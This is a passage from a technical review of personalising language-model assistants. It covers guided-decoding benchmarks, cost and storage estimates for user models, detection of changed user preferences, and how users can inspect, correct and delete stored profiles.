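| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% | 43.6% | 37.6 |
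| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% | – | 45.5 |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 47.4 |
| Eight similar examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

On Reddit, only LoRe kept its accuracy when guiding the language model. With PReF, VPL or the pooled model, the combined score was less accurate at picking the preferred response than the language model alone. Across methods, Kendall's τ between the two measures was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings of the methods and 0 means unrelated rankings. These correlations are rough because there were so few methods. The comparison with the unguided model is also slightly uneven, because the unguided score is an average over tokens while the guided score is a sum, which favours shorter responses.

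On PRISM, the correlation was 0.17 to 0.29, and no personalised method ranked responses better than the pooled model, in line with the results of Cai and colleagues. VPL had the highest policy accuracy with the two smaller language models, at about 66%, and the pooled model had the highest with the two larger ones, at 64.5%. Each figure is based on one choice per user, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

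The clearest result is that ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of how closely generated titles matched the real ones. LoRe and the pooled model differed by 19 points in ranking accuracy, but their titles were equally close to the real ones. A variant of LoRe ranked as accurately as the pooled model, yet its titles scored 41.1, below those written with no reward model. Policy accuracy was no better a predictor, and its correlation with word overlap was slightly negative at every model size.

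With the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, putting examples in the prompt worked better than every guided method. With the two smaller models, the best guided methods did better than examples, and eight random examples did worse than no personalisation. Current commercial models are far larger than any of these, so for an assistant built on one, examples are the natural first choice. This is consistent with Ryan and colleagues' results with past comparisons.

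The study also shows that developers learn very little by testing a reward function with its own scores, because a weak method can still score well. When each reward function scored the titles it had guided against unguided ones, the pooled model scored its own higher 99.9% of the time. GenARM, a pooled reward model designed to score individual tokens, did so almost every time, even though at 7 billion parameters its titles were slightly further from the real ones than unguided titles were.

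These results are stronger evidence against guided decoding than against reward functions in general. The study did not test best-of-N, which uses reward functions to score finished responses, as they are trained to do. Rezk and colleagues also had to alter PReF so that it could score single, unfinished responses. Pref-LaMP also has a weakness: the rejected title in each pair belongs to another paper on a similar topic. A model can therefore pick the title that fits the abstract without any information about the author, which may be why the pooled model reached 85%. Like other tests built on people's own writing, Pref-LaMP also measures how well a model drafts text in their name rather than how well it answers their questions.

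### The monthly cost of 300 turns

The cost of personalising one user's answers for a month is

S/M + U × c + R × (p × i + g)

S is the set-up cost, and M is the number of months the system uses the result. U is the number of updates per month, and c is the cost of each update. R is the number of responses, p is the number of profile tokens in each prompt, i is the price of an input token, and g is the cost of any extra generation. The formula leaves out the ordinary cost of answering.

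The cost of shared set-up per user falls as the number of users grows. The simulated Attributes choices used to set up PReF would have taken people about 140 hours to make, which would cost $2,800 at $20 an hour. Spread over a year, that is 23 cents a month per user with 1,000 users, or $4.67 with 50.

Suppose Ana has 300 turns a month, each with a 100-token question and a 500-token answer. OpenAI's token-based pricing for ChatGPT lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Its rates for the larger GPT-6 Astra match the developer prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the Sol rates should be a fair guide to what a developer would pay.

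A weekly summary has no set-up cost. Each of the month's four updates reads 45,000 tokens of new conversation and a 500-token profile, then writes a new profile of the same length. Each update costs 9.6 cents, so the four cost 38 cents. Reading the profile 300 times adds 30 cents, bringing the monthly total to 68 cents. The total would be $3.42 with GPT-6 Astra and $2.74 at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are $8 for input and $40 for output.

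Best-of-8 generates seven extra answers for each response. At 500 tokens each, they cost 3.5 cents per response, or $10.50 a month. The model also has to process the prompt seven more times, which for a 1,500-token prompt adds $6.30 a month at full price, or 63 cents if every repeat comes from the cache. The monthly total is $11.13 to $16.80, before the cost of running the reward function. Replacing the reward function with GPT-6 Sol as the judge, which would read about 6,000 tokens per response, would add $3.60 a month. If the model reasons at length before answering, that reasoning is also billed as output for all eight answers.

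Most of HyperTrace's computation goes into updating the hypotheses. Shen and colleagues report an average cost of $0.0280 per turn on PRISM with GPT-5, or $8.40 for 300 turns. A cheaper version that mixes GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini costs $0.0131 per turn, or $3.93 for the same number of turns, and keeps 95.8% of the full version's accuracy in predicting choices.

These averages probably include the 49% of PRISM's exchanges that HyperTrace skips. When the researchers removed the filter, the average cost rose by 46% to $0.0410 per turn. An average over processed turns alone should have fallen slightly, because each turn then needed fewer calls. If a full update costs $0.0410, updating on 51% of turns comes to $0.0208 per turn, which leaves $0.0072 of the original $0.0280 average for the filter's five checks on every turn. Multiplying by 300 is therefore correct, and halving the result to allow for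 skipped turns would count the saving twice.

Ana's own bill could be higher, because her answers are longer than PRISM's and would take more tokens to compare. HyperTrace also needs a second answer for each comparison. At GPT-6 Sol's price, this would add $1.50 a month if the assistant wrote one on every turn, or 30 cents if it wrote one on every fifth turn.

| Design | Monthly cost for 300 turns |
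|---|---|
| Weekly summary | $0.68 |
| Eight past examples in each prompt (2,000 tokens) | $1.20 |
| HyperTrace, mixed models | $3.93 |
| HyperTrace, GPT-5 throughout | $8.40 |
| Best-of-8, with cached prompts | $11.13 |
| Best-of-8, without caching | $16.80 |

The HyperTrace rows use what its researchers paid, and the others use GPT-6 Sol's prices. The cheapest design may not be the best value, since HyperTrace predicted choices better than even a summary revised after every choice, and one revised weekly might do worse. But the table shows that writing unused answers soon costs more than maintaining even an elaborate text profile, so it would make sense to save best-of-8 for answers that matter. If Ana used it only for 30 important emails a month, it would cost $1.11 to $1.68.

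### Storage

LoRA adapters are small because they describe a change to a large matrix with two thin ones. A matrix 4,096 numbers wide and 4,096 high has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the adapter multiplies a 4,096 × 8 matrix by an 8 × 4,096 one, which takes only 65,536 weights. For two such matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is

65,536 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 weights

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, this comes to about 8.4 megabytes. The table compares it with other user models.

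| What the system stores | Size for one user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Six reward weights at 32 bits | 24 bytes | 24 megabytes |
| 500-token summary | About 2 kilobytes | 2 gigabytes |
| 100 hypotheses, each with a search embedding | About 0.6 megabytes | 0.6 terabytes |
| Rank-8 adapter | 8.4 megabytes | 8.4 terabytes |
| GistPilot prefix | 14.7 megabytes | 14.7 terabytes |

The prefix has only 256 slots but is larger than the adapter, because GistPilot's model, Qwen2.5-7B, needs 1,024 numbers per slot in each of its 28 layers. Nearly all the space for the hypotheses goes to the embeddings that HyperTrace uses to find relevant ones. Each embedding contains 1,536 numbers and takes up about 6 kilobytes.

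A large provider could store user models of any of these sizes without much difficulty. The reward weights take only 24 bytes because the features they refer to are in a shared model, and they can't be used without it. If the system keeps the original conversations, they can take up as much space as an adapter. Ana's would take about 0.7 megabytes a month, or 8.6 megabytes a year.

### Caching and batching

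When a prompt starts with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can load the keys and values it has already computed, so it charges less for that cached input. In October 2025, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. On those terms, caching saves money from the second question onwards. If Ana asks only one question, caching the text costs 25% more than sending it normally.

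Caching can greatly reduce the cost of reading a long history. Suppose she asks her 300 questions in 30 sessions of ten, with the questions in each session close enough together that the cache doesn't expire. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 to write them to the cache and $1 to read them from it. Including a 32,000-token history in every prompt would cost $96 a month without caching and $20.64 with it. A 2,000-token summary would cost $6.00 and $1.29. The summary is still much cheaper, but with caching it saves about $19 a month instead of $90. The saving is smaller still with Claude Fable 5.2, because reading from its cache costs a fortieth of the normal input price.

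How much caching saves depends on where the personal text goes in the prompt. Instructions that all users share should come first, then the profile, then the conversation. A weekly summary stays the same throughout a session, so everything before the newest message can come from the cache. HyperTrace can change its profile after any turn, and each change makes the provider process everything after the profile again. Putting such a profile at the end of the prompt avoids the reprocessing.

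Batching matters most for adapters. A GPU spends much of its time loading a model's weights from memory, so providers batch many users' requests together and load the weights once for all of them. Merging Ana's adapter into the model would prevent the provider from batching her requests with other users', because nobody else could use the merged weights. If the provider keeps the adapters separate, the shared matrices can process everyone's tokens together, and each user's thin matrices add a correction. For a 4,096-wide matrix, the correction adds 0.4% to the arithmetic.

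Sharing a GPU can cut the cost substantially. If each answer took ten seconds on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour, Ana's 300 answers would cost $2.50 if she had the GPU to herself, but about 8 cents if 32 users shared it at the same speed. Ten gigabytes of GPU memory would hold nearly 1,200 adapters of this size, and the provider could load the others when their users return. PAD also lets users share the same weights, but its second model takes up memory that could otherwise serve more users. Personalized Soups gains least from sharing because every mixture is a separate set of 7 billion weights, or 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

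A school with 50 users that runs its own model gains little from batching, because it will seldom have more than one or two requests to process at once. It also pays for its GPU while the GPU is idle. Sending text to a commercial API is likely to be cheaper for the school than using an adapter, even if training the adapter costs nothing, because the API provider can batch the school's requests with those of other customers.

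## Detecting that a user's preferences have changed

The costs so far apply to a user model that is still accurate. When Ana leaves the insurer to teach, parts of her user model become inaccurate, and the system has to infer which parts from ambiguous evidence.

### Four explanations for one choice

In her second week at the school, Ana asks for the compound interest formula and picks the longer of two answers, the one that explains the reasoning. Her profile records a preference for formulas without explanation. The mismatch has four possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

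| Explanation | Ana's case | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | She now explains formulas to pupils, so she wants the reasoning from now on | Store the new preference and mark the old one as ended |
| Passing need | She is covering one lesson for a sick colleague | Give the reasoning today and leave the profile alone |
| Noise | The two answers were about equally good, and on another day she would have picked the other | Nothing |
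| Wrong first inference | She never disliked explanations, but at the insurer she already knew the mathematics | Correct the stored preference and reinterpret the old choices |

A system can easily mistake a wrong first inference for a change in the user's preferences, because the profile needs editing either way. If Ana's preference has changed, she will still want the reasoning when she teaches compound interest again next year, but if she has only ever skipped explanations of things she already knew, she will skip the reasoning that time. To tell these cases apart, the system has to keep her old choices as well as the conclusion it drew from them.

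People often choose inconsistently between options they like about equally. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between the same pairs of responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices they had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. A system that records how strongly Ana preferred an answer can therefore give less weight to her weak preferences when judging whether her preferences have changed.

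Repetition also helps separate noise from change. When *PersonaMem-v3* infers preferences from social media logs, it treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change. It accepts a lasting preference only at a support score of 20 for explicit actions, such as likes, or 50 for implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end. An interest tied to a trip or a purchase needs a score of only 3, since there is less time for evidence to build up. The researchers chose these thresholds for one dataset with over 4,000 events per user a month, far more than Ana's choices would provide.

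A system can mishandle a passing need by storing it too long. People interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described AI companions that still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. One participant said of a temporary mood that "one week is enough". *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, saves "I usually spend forty dollars" to the user's profile but keeps "Only sixty tonight" with that evening's task.

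A model can also make the mistake of applying a preference that is still valid when the situation calls for something else. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the preference fits only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. When the user's wristband had only enough credit for the self-serve urn, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later.

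The models relied on the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and answered both appropriately in only 4% to 18%. The scoring was strict and counted even implicit reliance on the preference as a failure where the preference didn't fit. When the models chose from four ready-made answers instead, they got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs, so some of them can judge a situation better than the answers they write themselves suggest.

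### How many contrary choices it takes

Suppose Ana's preference really has changed. She picked a bare formula over an explained one in all 20 of her choices so far, but from now on she always picks the explained one.

A reward function fitted to all her choices gives each the same weight. If the pairs all differ in the same way, and we ignore the penalty on large weights, the predicted chance that she wants the bare formula is its share of her choices. After 20 old choices for the bare formula, that share falls to 80% with five new choices against it, 67% with ten and 50% with twenty. With 200 old choices, it would take 200 new ones to reach 50%. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) note that ordinary fitting treats a change in preferences as noise in the data.

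Their remedy is to multiply each choice's term in the fit by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the user made the choice, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If every choice counts as one time step, the latest has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, and the one before that γ². After n new choices, the old and new ones balance when

γⁿ (2 − γ²⁰) = 1

With γ at 0.95, n is 9.7, so the tenth new choice changes the prediction. With 200 old choices, it would take only 14 new ones, because the discount limits the total weight of old choices.

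However, discounting older choices makes the estimate less steady. In the long run, an estimate with a discount of 0.95 is about as noisy as one based on 39 equally weighted choices, and an estimate with a discount of 0.8 is as noisy as one based on nine. If Ana's preferences had not changed and she picked the bare formula 80% of the time, the estimate would typically move between 74% and 86% with a discount of 0.95, and between 67% and 93% with a discount of 0.8.

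A discount also reduces the weight of evidence for preferences that nothing has contradicted. If Ana made 40 choices about teaching in her first term and none about history, a discount of 0.95 would cut the weight of her older history choices to 13% or less. Counting time separately for each subject would prevent this.

In tests by Son and colleagues, discounting beat ordinary training by as much as 20 percentage points when many preferences had changed recently, and matched it when none had changed. However, the changes were simulated, and they were made to pooled data rather than to individual users' data. For one dataset, the researchers also set the discount using the date of the change, which a deployed system wouldn't know.

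Evidence from real users supports discounting older texts somewhat, but not at a single rate. *WASP* (2026) found that people's product reviews and paper abstracts became less similar to their earlier ones as time passed. It also found that a user's newest texts helped to predict their writing better than a stranger's texts did. The user's oldest texts kept about half of that advantage in one dataset but only 7% in the other. Some of this change may reflect new subjects rather than new tastes.

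Weighted hypotheses adapt to a changed preference no faster than an undiscounted reward function if each new choice is as informative as each old one. Suppose the hypothesis "wants bare formulas" gives each old choice a probability of 0.7 and "wants explanations" gives it 0.3, with the figures reversed for new choices. Each old choice multiplies the odds in favour of "wants bare formulas" by 7/3 and each new one divides them by 7/3, so it takes 20 new choices to cancel 20 old ones, as it does with the reward function.

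Resampling changes this. With such lopsided odds, HyperTrace would have dropped "wants explanations" long before Ana changed jobs. If the language model proposes it again with a starting weight of 0.1 against 0.9, it overtakes the other hypothesis after three choices, because the earlier evidence against it no longer counts. The consolidation step in HyperTrace's long-term memory also acts as a discount of 0.63 per conversation in the earlier example.

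A summary can turn after a single remark, since the model only has to rewrite a sentence. The table compares the designs.

| Design | New choices needed after 20 old ones | After 200 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function, no discount | 20 | 200 |
| Reward function, discount of 0.95 | 10 | 14 |
| Reward function, discount of 0.9 | 6 | 7 |
| Reward function, discount of 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Hypotheses, both kept throughout | 20 | 200 |
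| Hypotheses, new one added at a weight of 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Summary | 1 remark | 1 remark |

None of these methods can adapt to a change in preferences before the first evidence of it arrives. For this reason, the estimates in *PREFER* (2026), which adjusts its weights after each interaction, lagged behind a simulated change.

Because the running summary updates quickly, it can easily be overwritten when it shouldn't be. In the PRISM test by Shen and colleagues, the summary adapted quickly to new topics, but its scores fell sharply around the 20th exchange, when 41 of the 50 users started a new conversation, presumably because it had been fitted to the previous topic.

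One safeguard is to keep the old preference, as *Reglos* does with facts, so that the system still has it if the new entry turns out to be a passing need. *EvoMemState* (2026) also links the old preference to the new one and labels whether the new one replaces the old or contradicts it in a way the system cannot yet resolve. *TransMem* (2026) stores the change itself as a separate record, because a user may ask for advice without mentioning the event that changed the preference.

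### How often life events change preferences

How readily a system should infer that a preference has changed depends on how often people's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences in areas such as food, daily rhythms, risk and work style. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again.

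The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

The result depends on the threshold the researchers chose. With a threshold of one point, 69.6% of events would count, and with four points only 6.6%. Many one-point moves are probably noise, and even large moves can happen without an event. The 17.5% figure does not subtract the movement that would occur in any two weeks. The sample is unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and all but one were under 40. Starting a new career may well change more than the average planned experience does. The results also do not directly measure how people want an assistant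 to answer.

Even so, the figure gives a rough starting probability for Ana. An average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved in the events that counted, so any one of the related preferences has about an 8% chance of moving this far. Suppose she picks the kind of formula she prefers 80% of the time. Each contrary choice then multiplies the odds of a change by four, so one raises the probability to 26%, two to 58% and three to 85%. If nothing had happened in her life and the starting probability were 1%, three would raise it only to 39%. A system could therefore discount older evidence slowly in ordinary months and faster for a few weeks after a life event.

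### Six months of conversation

Li and colleagues used the survey to build a test of whether language models detect such changes. Their generator sets a simulated user's preferences and when they change, then writes six months of conversation to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, though some users reveal it in later conversations.

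In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes the assistant to answer with stories. After further events, including a fire at the restaurant, she starts to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The right answer is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong answers is a story, which she used to prefer.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, each with five possible answers. When a user's preference has changed and the history contains the earlier preference, one of the wrong answers matches the earlier one. The average history is about 163,000 tokens long.

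The best of 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly by design, because Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history. This removed more than 90% of the candidate questions, and in most of those left, the obvious answer is wrong. When three wrong answers out of five were enough to keep a question, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The scores therefore don't show how often an assistant would misjudge a user in ordinary conversation.

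A better measure of outdated beliefs is how often a model picks the outdated answer when it is wrong. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers, this rate would be 25%. All 25 models exceeded that, averaging 29.2%. They were also, on average, 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

Both effects are modest, and the first varied among the three language models that wrote the conversations. The outdated answer made up 38.2% of errors on questions from OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on questions from the other two, about what chance predicts. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences was similar for all three. Models seem to miss changes, but most of their errors on this benchmark have other causes, since they also did poorly on unchanged preferences.

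### Why better retrieval doesn't help

When Li and colleagues replaced the history with the ten most relevant or most recent messages, accuracy on changed preferences fell for all five models they tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. A search that found the right passages would help if the models were simply losing the evidence in a long history, but keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random (22.1%). A message about a new job doesn't mention explanations of formulas, so a search based on a question about formulas is unlikely to return it.

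Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to extract facts as conversations arrive, did not improve on the full history either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. Both scores are close to chance, so the test can't show whether Mem0 would help a stronger model.

A further experiment with two newer models helped narrow down the cause. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations: those that revealed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later revealed the new preference. They also tried adding one sentence in which the user says what has changed.

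| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better when given only the relevant conversations, so even perfect retrieval would not have helped. Taking notes made the models do worse, even though they had instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. Summary profiles could have the same problem, because a model that misses a change while reading will also leave it out of the summary.

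Stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. In a control experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox did not change GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but raised Gemini's by 4.6 points, so the content of the statement may account for only about half of Gemini's gain. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well as the plain statement.

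People can often make the inference that the models missed. Annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority answer among three annotators was right on 86.7% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to judge which response fits the preference, but the result shows that most of the changes can be inferred.

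How the user states a change also seems to matter. In a separate test, Li and colleagues rewrote the conversations so that users stated both old and new preferences explicitly. Average accuracy rose by only about one point, and a larger share of the models' wrong answers were the outdated one. The two tests used different models and history lengths, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests storing "since September, wants the reasoning instead of bare formulas" rather than two separate preferences that the model has to reconcile.

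### Memories that no longer hold

Facts about a user raise the same problem. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark only implies that an earlier memory is no longer true. In half of them, the remark and the memory concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the consequence is indirect, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg.

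Each scenario comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old memory still holds. The second assumes that it does, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan for the daily commute. The third is a request that depends on the current situation, such as one for a travel plan for the week. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall. When the two remarks concerned the same thing, it recognised the outdated memory 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% of the time if the question assumed the memory still held. When the newer remark affected the old memory only indirectly, the figures were 69% and 14%.

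Memory systems mostly did no better than the underlying model alone. With GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 scored 8.3% and the model alone scored 8.7%. LightMem, the best existing system, scored 17.8%. When new evidence came in, LightMem's top three search results included the old memory 60.5% of the time, but it identified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a system that makes this judgement as soon as new information arrives. It looks for memories that the information could affect, including indirectly, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. With the same GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated memories and rejecting false assumptions. On requests for practical help, it scored 32% to 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

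Every scenario in *STALE* contains a real conflict, so a system that discards memories too readily would not score worse for it. But in practice, if a user who cycles to work injures a leg and the assistant deletes its memory of the commute, the assistant will have to relearn it when the leg heals.

### Asking after a life event

An assistant that hears about Ana's new job could ask, "Do you still want formulas without the reasoning?" Her reply would supply the kind of sentence that helped the models in *HorizonBench*. Nobody has tested this directly, since Li and colleagues wrote the sentences themselves and placed them in short histories. GPT-6 Astra also got half the questions wrong even after reading the change in plain words, so the system would have to update the profile with her answer, not just leave it in the conversation.

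The human study suggests asking one question first. About five events in six did not produce a large change in several preferences, so a long questionnaire after every event would mostly waste the user's time. If Ana says her preference has changed, the system can ask about related ones, using the same correlations that CAPE uses for new users to choose them. Memories that CUPMEM marks as unknown would be good candidates to ask about. For a sensitive event such as an illness, the question can name the preference without mentioning the event.

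The timing of the question also matters, because on her first day Ana may not know what she will want as a teacher. A good time to ask is when she first makes a choice that goes against her profile after the event. In the example above, the probability that her preferences have changed is then 26%, which is too low to justify rewriting her profile but high enough to justify asking her a quick question.

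A summary can include her answer as a dated sentence, and a set of hypotheses can add it with a high starting weight. A reward function can't use a sentence directly, so the system could sharply discount her old choices about formulas and offer her a few new comparisons, which would take her several minutes instead of a few seconds.

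## Letting users inspect, correct and delete what is held

Ana can also open the settings herself instead of waiting for the assistant to ask. She will want to see what the system holds about her, correct it, or delete it. Storing her profile as text instead of a row of numbers mainly makes it easier for her to read. Whether a correction lasts or a deletion works depends more on what else the system has stored.

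Suppose Ana disputes the sentence "wants formulas without explanation". She says she never disliked explanations, but she already knew the mathematics when she worked at the insurer. She also wants the assistant to forget that she was looking for another job while she still worked there.

| User model | Show me what you hold | This is wrong | Forget this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Print the numbers with a label for each feature | Change the weight, and exclude or relabel the choices behind it | Delete the choices concerned and refit |
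| Summary | Print the text | Edit the sentence, and store the edit where a rewrite cannot undo it | Delete the source messages, notes and old versions, then rebuild |
| Hypotheses | Print each sentence with its weight and the choices behind it | Reword or remove it, then recalculate the other weights | Delete it, related hypotheses, their search embeddings and the source choices |
| Adapter | Compare answers with and without it | Retrain on corrected examples | Retrain without the examples, or delete the whole adapter |

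### What a profile page leaves out

Ana can read a summary as it stands, but it may not contain everything the model draws on. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the memory summary as a high-level view that can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources it does not list individually. Some answers come with a list of the chats, files or emails that contributed, but that list can also be incomplete. Ana can also ask the model what it remembers, though its reply may be incomplete.

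Dash and colleagues got a fuller view because the 80 people in their study had requested copies of their data under European law. ChatGPT held saved memories for 65 of them, 2,050 entries in all. Most of the psychological entries recorded a wish or preference. About 7% of all entries fell into specially protected categories such as health, which OpenAI's policy said ChatGPT would store only on request. Users had asked for only 4% of all entries, so ChatGPT must have stored some of the protected entries without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similarly low share of requests in a larger sample, where direct commands accounted for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

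Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said, but this is generous, because the figure is an average overlap in words and the text used for comparison included ChatGPT's own earlier entries. The overlap was 63% when the comparison used only the user's messages in the same conversation, though that misses anything the user had said before. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may be sound, because GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files. Others go too far. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. With about 32 entries per person, each user would have roughly three doubtful ones to find.

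A profile page would be more useful if it showed the evidence for each entry. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to recommend content on Instagram and Facebook. The system writes a user's interests as short phrases and links each inferred interest to things the user did, such as watching a video. The researchers chose to require at least three supporting events. The same kind of link would let an assistant show Ana the choices behind each hypothesis, which would be more informative than a weight of 0.48.

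However, an entry can be wrong even when the evidence for it is accurate. When 393 people reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated 88.5% accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one (41% of rejections) was that they had viewed the content without any personal interest in it. Another 29% of rejections concerned passing interests. In these cases the system had recorded the behaviour correctly, and only the user could say that the conclusion was wrong.

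### Reading a numerical model

Ana's reward weights are also easy to display. A page could show "brevity 0.57, formality 0.19", using labels like those GPT-4 suggested for PReF's features. But each label is a guess about a feature that nobody designed to have a simple meaning.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the parts of a reward function meaningful during training. The function uses a router to weight several scoring experts for each prompt. With conventional training, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight, so none had a distinct role. They added terms that encourage the router to use few experts for any one prompt but all of them across many prompts. Another term penalises experts whose scores rise and fall together.

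They first tested this on questions from four areas: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. For each expert, they looked at the 50 prompts that relied on it most. Although training never used the area labels, on average 85% of these prompts came from a single area, compared with 61% for conventionally trained experts. The table shows the effect on how often each model picked the preferred response.

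| Reward model | Four-area test | General preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 70.7% | 83.5% |
| Conventional experts | 72.9% | 84.8% |
| Legible experts | 70.2% | 83.8% |

The legible version therefore scored one to three points below conventional experts and almost the same as an ordinary reward model, but it gained far more from 50 examples of a new preference. In a separate test with individual users, adaptation raised the legible version's accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered the conventional one's by 0.7. Numerical models can evidently be made easier to inspect without making them worse at personalisation.

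The labels also had some practical meaning. When Wang and colleagues gave all the weight to the expert most associated with a desired quality, the model corrected over 60% of the choices it had got wrong without that expert. Randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, so the labels explain only part of the effect.

But Ana could not answer her question from most of these descriptions, because they describe the prompts that activate an expert, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and not what the expert rewards in an answer. She could learn that her mathematics questions go to expert 15, but not whether it favours bare formulas. The descriptions are also only a rough guide to routing. Whether a prompt fitted an expert's description had an average correlation of 0.38 with how much the router relied on that expert. A profile page would need a second set of labels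 that describe what each expert rewards, tested on responses.

### Why corrections come undone

Recommender researchers have long favoured profiles that people can edit. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argued for basing recommendations entirely on short text summaries, so that users could see and correct them. But editing a profile does not always change the recommendations. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) had a language model add new preferences to profiles, and the recommendations changed only after the researchers allowed longer profiles, because short ones had too little room to express the addition.

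An edit to Ana's summary would probably affect the next answer she gets, because the text goes straight into the prompt. But if the system rebuilds the summary every week from all her conversations, including months of requests for bare formulas, it may well write the old sentence again. A system that amends the previous summary is less likely to do this, since it doesn't reread the old conversations, but its errors accumulate.

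Guo and colleagues solve this by storing the user's edits separately from the system's inferences. Additions and removals override anything the system infers later, until the user changes them. An assistant could do the same with a short list of statements that Ana has confirmed, placed in the prompt alongside the summary.

Meta's system also needs several components to act on an edit. When users added interests, the system showed a matching video the same day for an average of 79.6% of them. In a randomised test, removing the components that find, promote and insert such videos lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. People liked videos matching their declared interests slightly more often than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%) but spent 10% less time on each. A system that learned mainly from viewing time could therefore come to recommend less of what users had asked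 for.

Refitting reward weights can undo a user's correction, just as rebuilding a summary can. Suppose Ana has picked the shorter answer ten times, each time from a pair that differed by one point on brevity. With the penalty used earlier, the best-fitting weight is about 1.6. If she moves it to zero with a slider and the system refits it overnight from the same ten choices, it returns to 1.6. To keep her correction, the system has to exclude those choices or record that she made them when she already knew the mathematics. The second option preserves more information, but it only helps if the shared features can represent familiarity with a subject.

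Deleting one hypothesis can distort the weights of the others. Ana's three earlier hypotheses had weights of 0.48 for work questions, 0.45 for office hours and 0.07 for formulas. If she deletes the first and the system rescales the rest to add up to 1, the office-hours hypothesis rises to 0.87, although she has said nothing to support it. It would be better to replace the deleted hypothesis with her own statement and give that statement most of the weight.

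Users cannot edit an adapter directly. An instruction in the prompt may counteract an old preference, but the preference remains in the weights until the provider retrains the adapter.

### Where a forgotten fact survives

Ana's job search is a typical thing to want forgotten. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. They give the example of a user who is happy for it to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job. If Ana deletes the message in which she mentioned her search, copies may remain in:

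- later messages, including the assistant's own replies
- extracted notes, batch summaries and old versions of her profile
- hypotheses and the embeddings that the system uses to search for them
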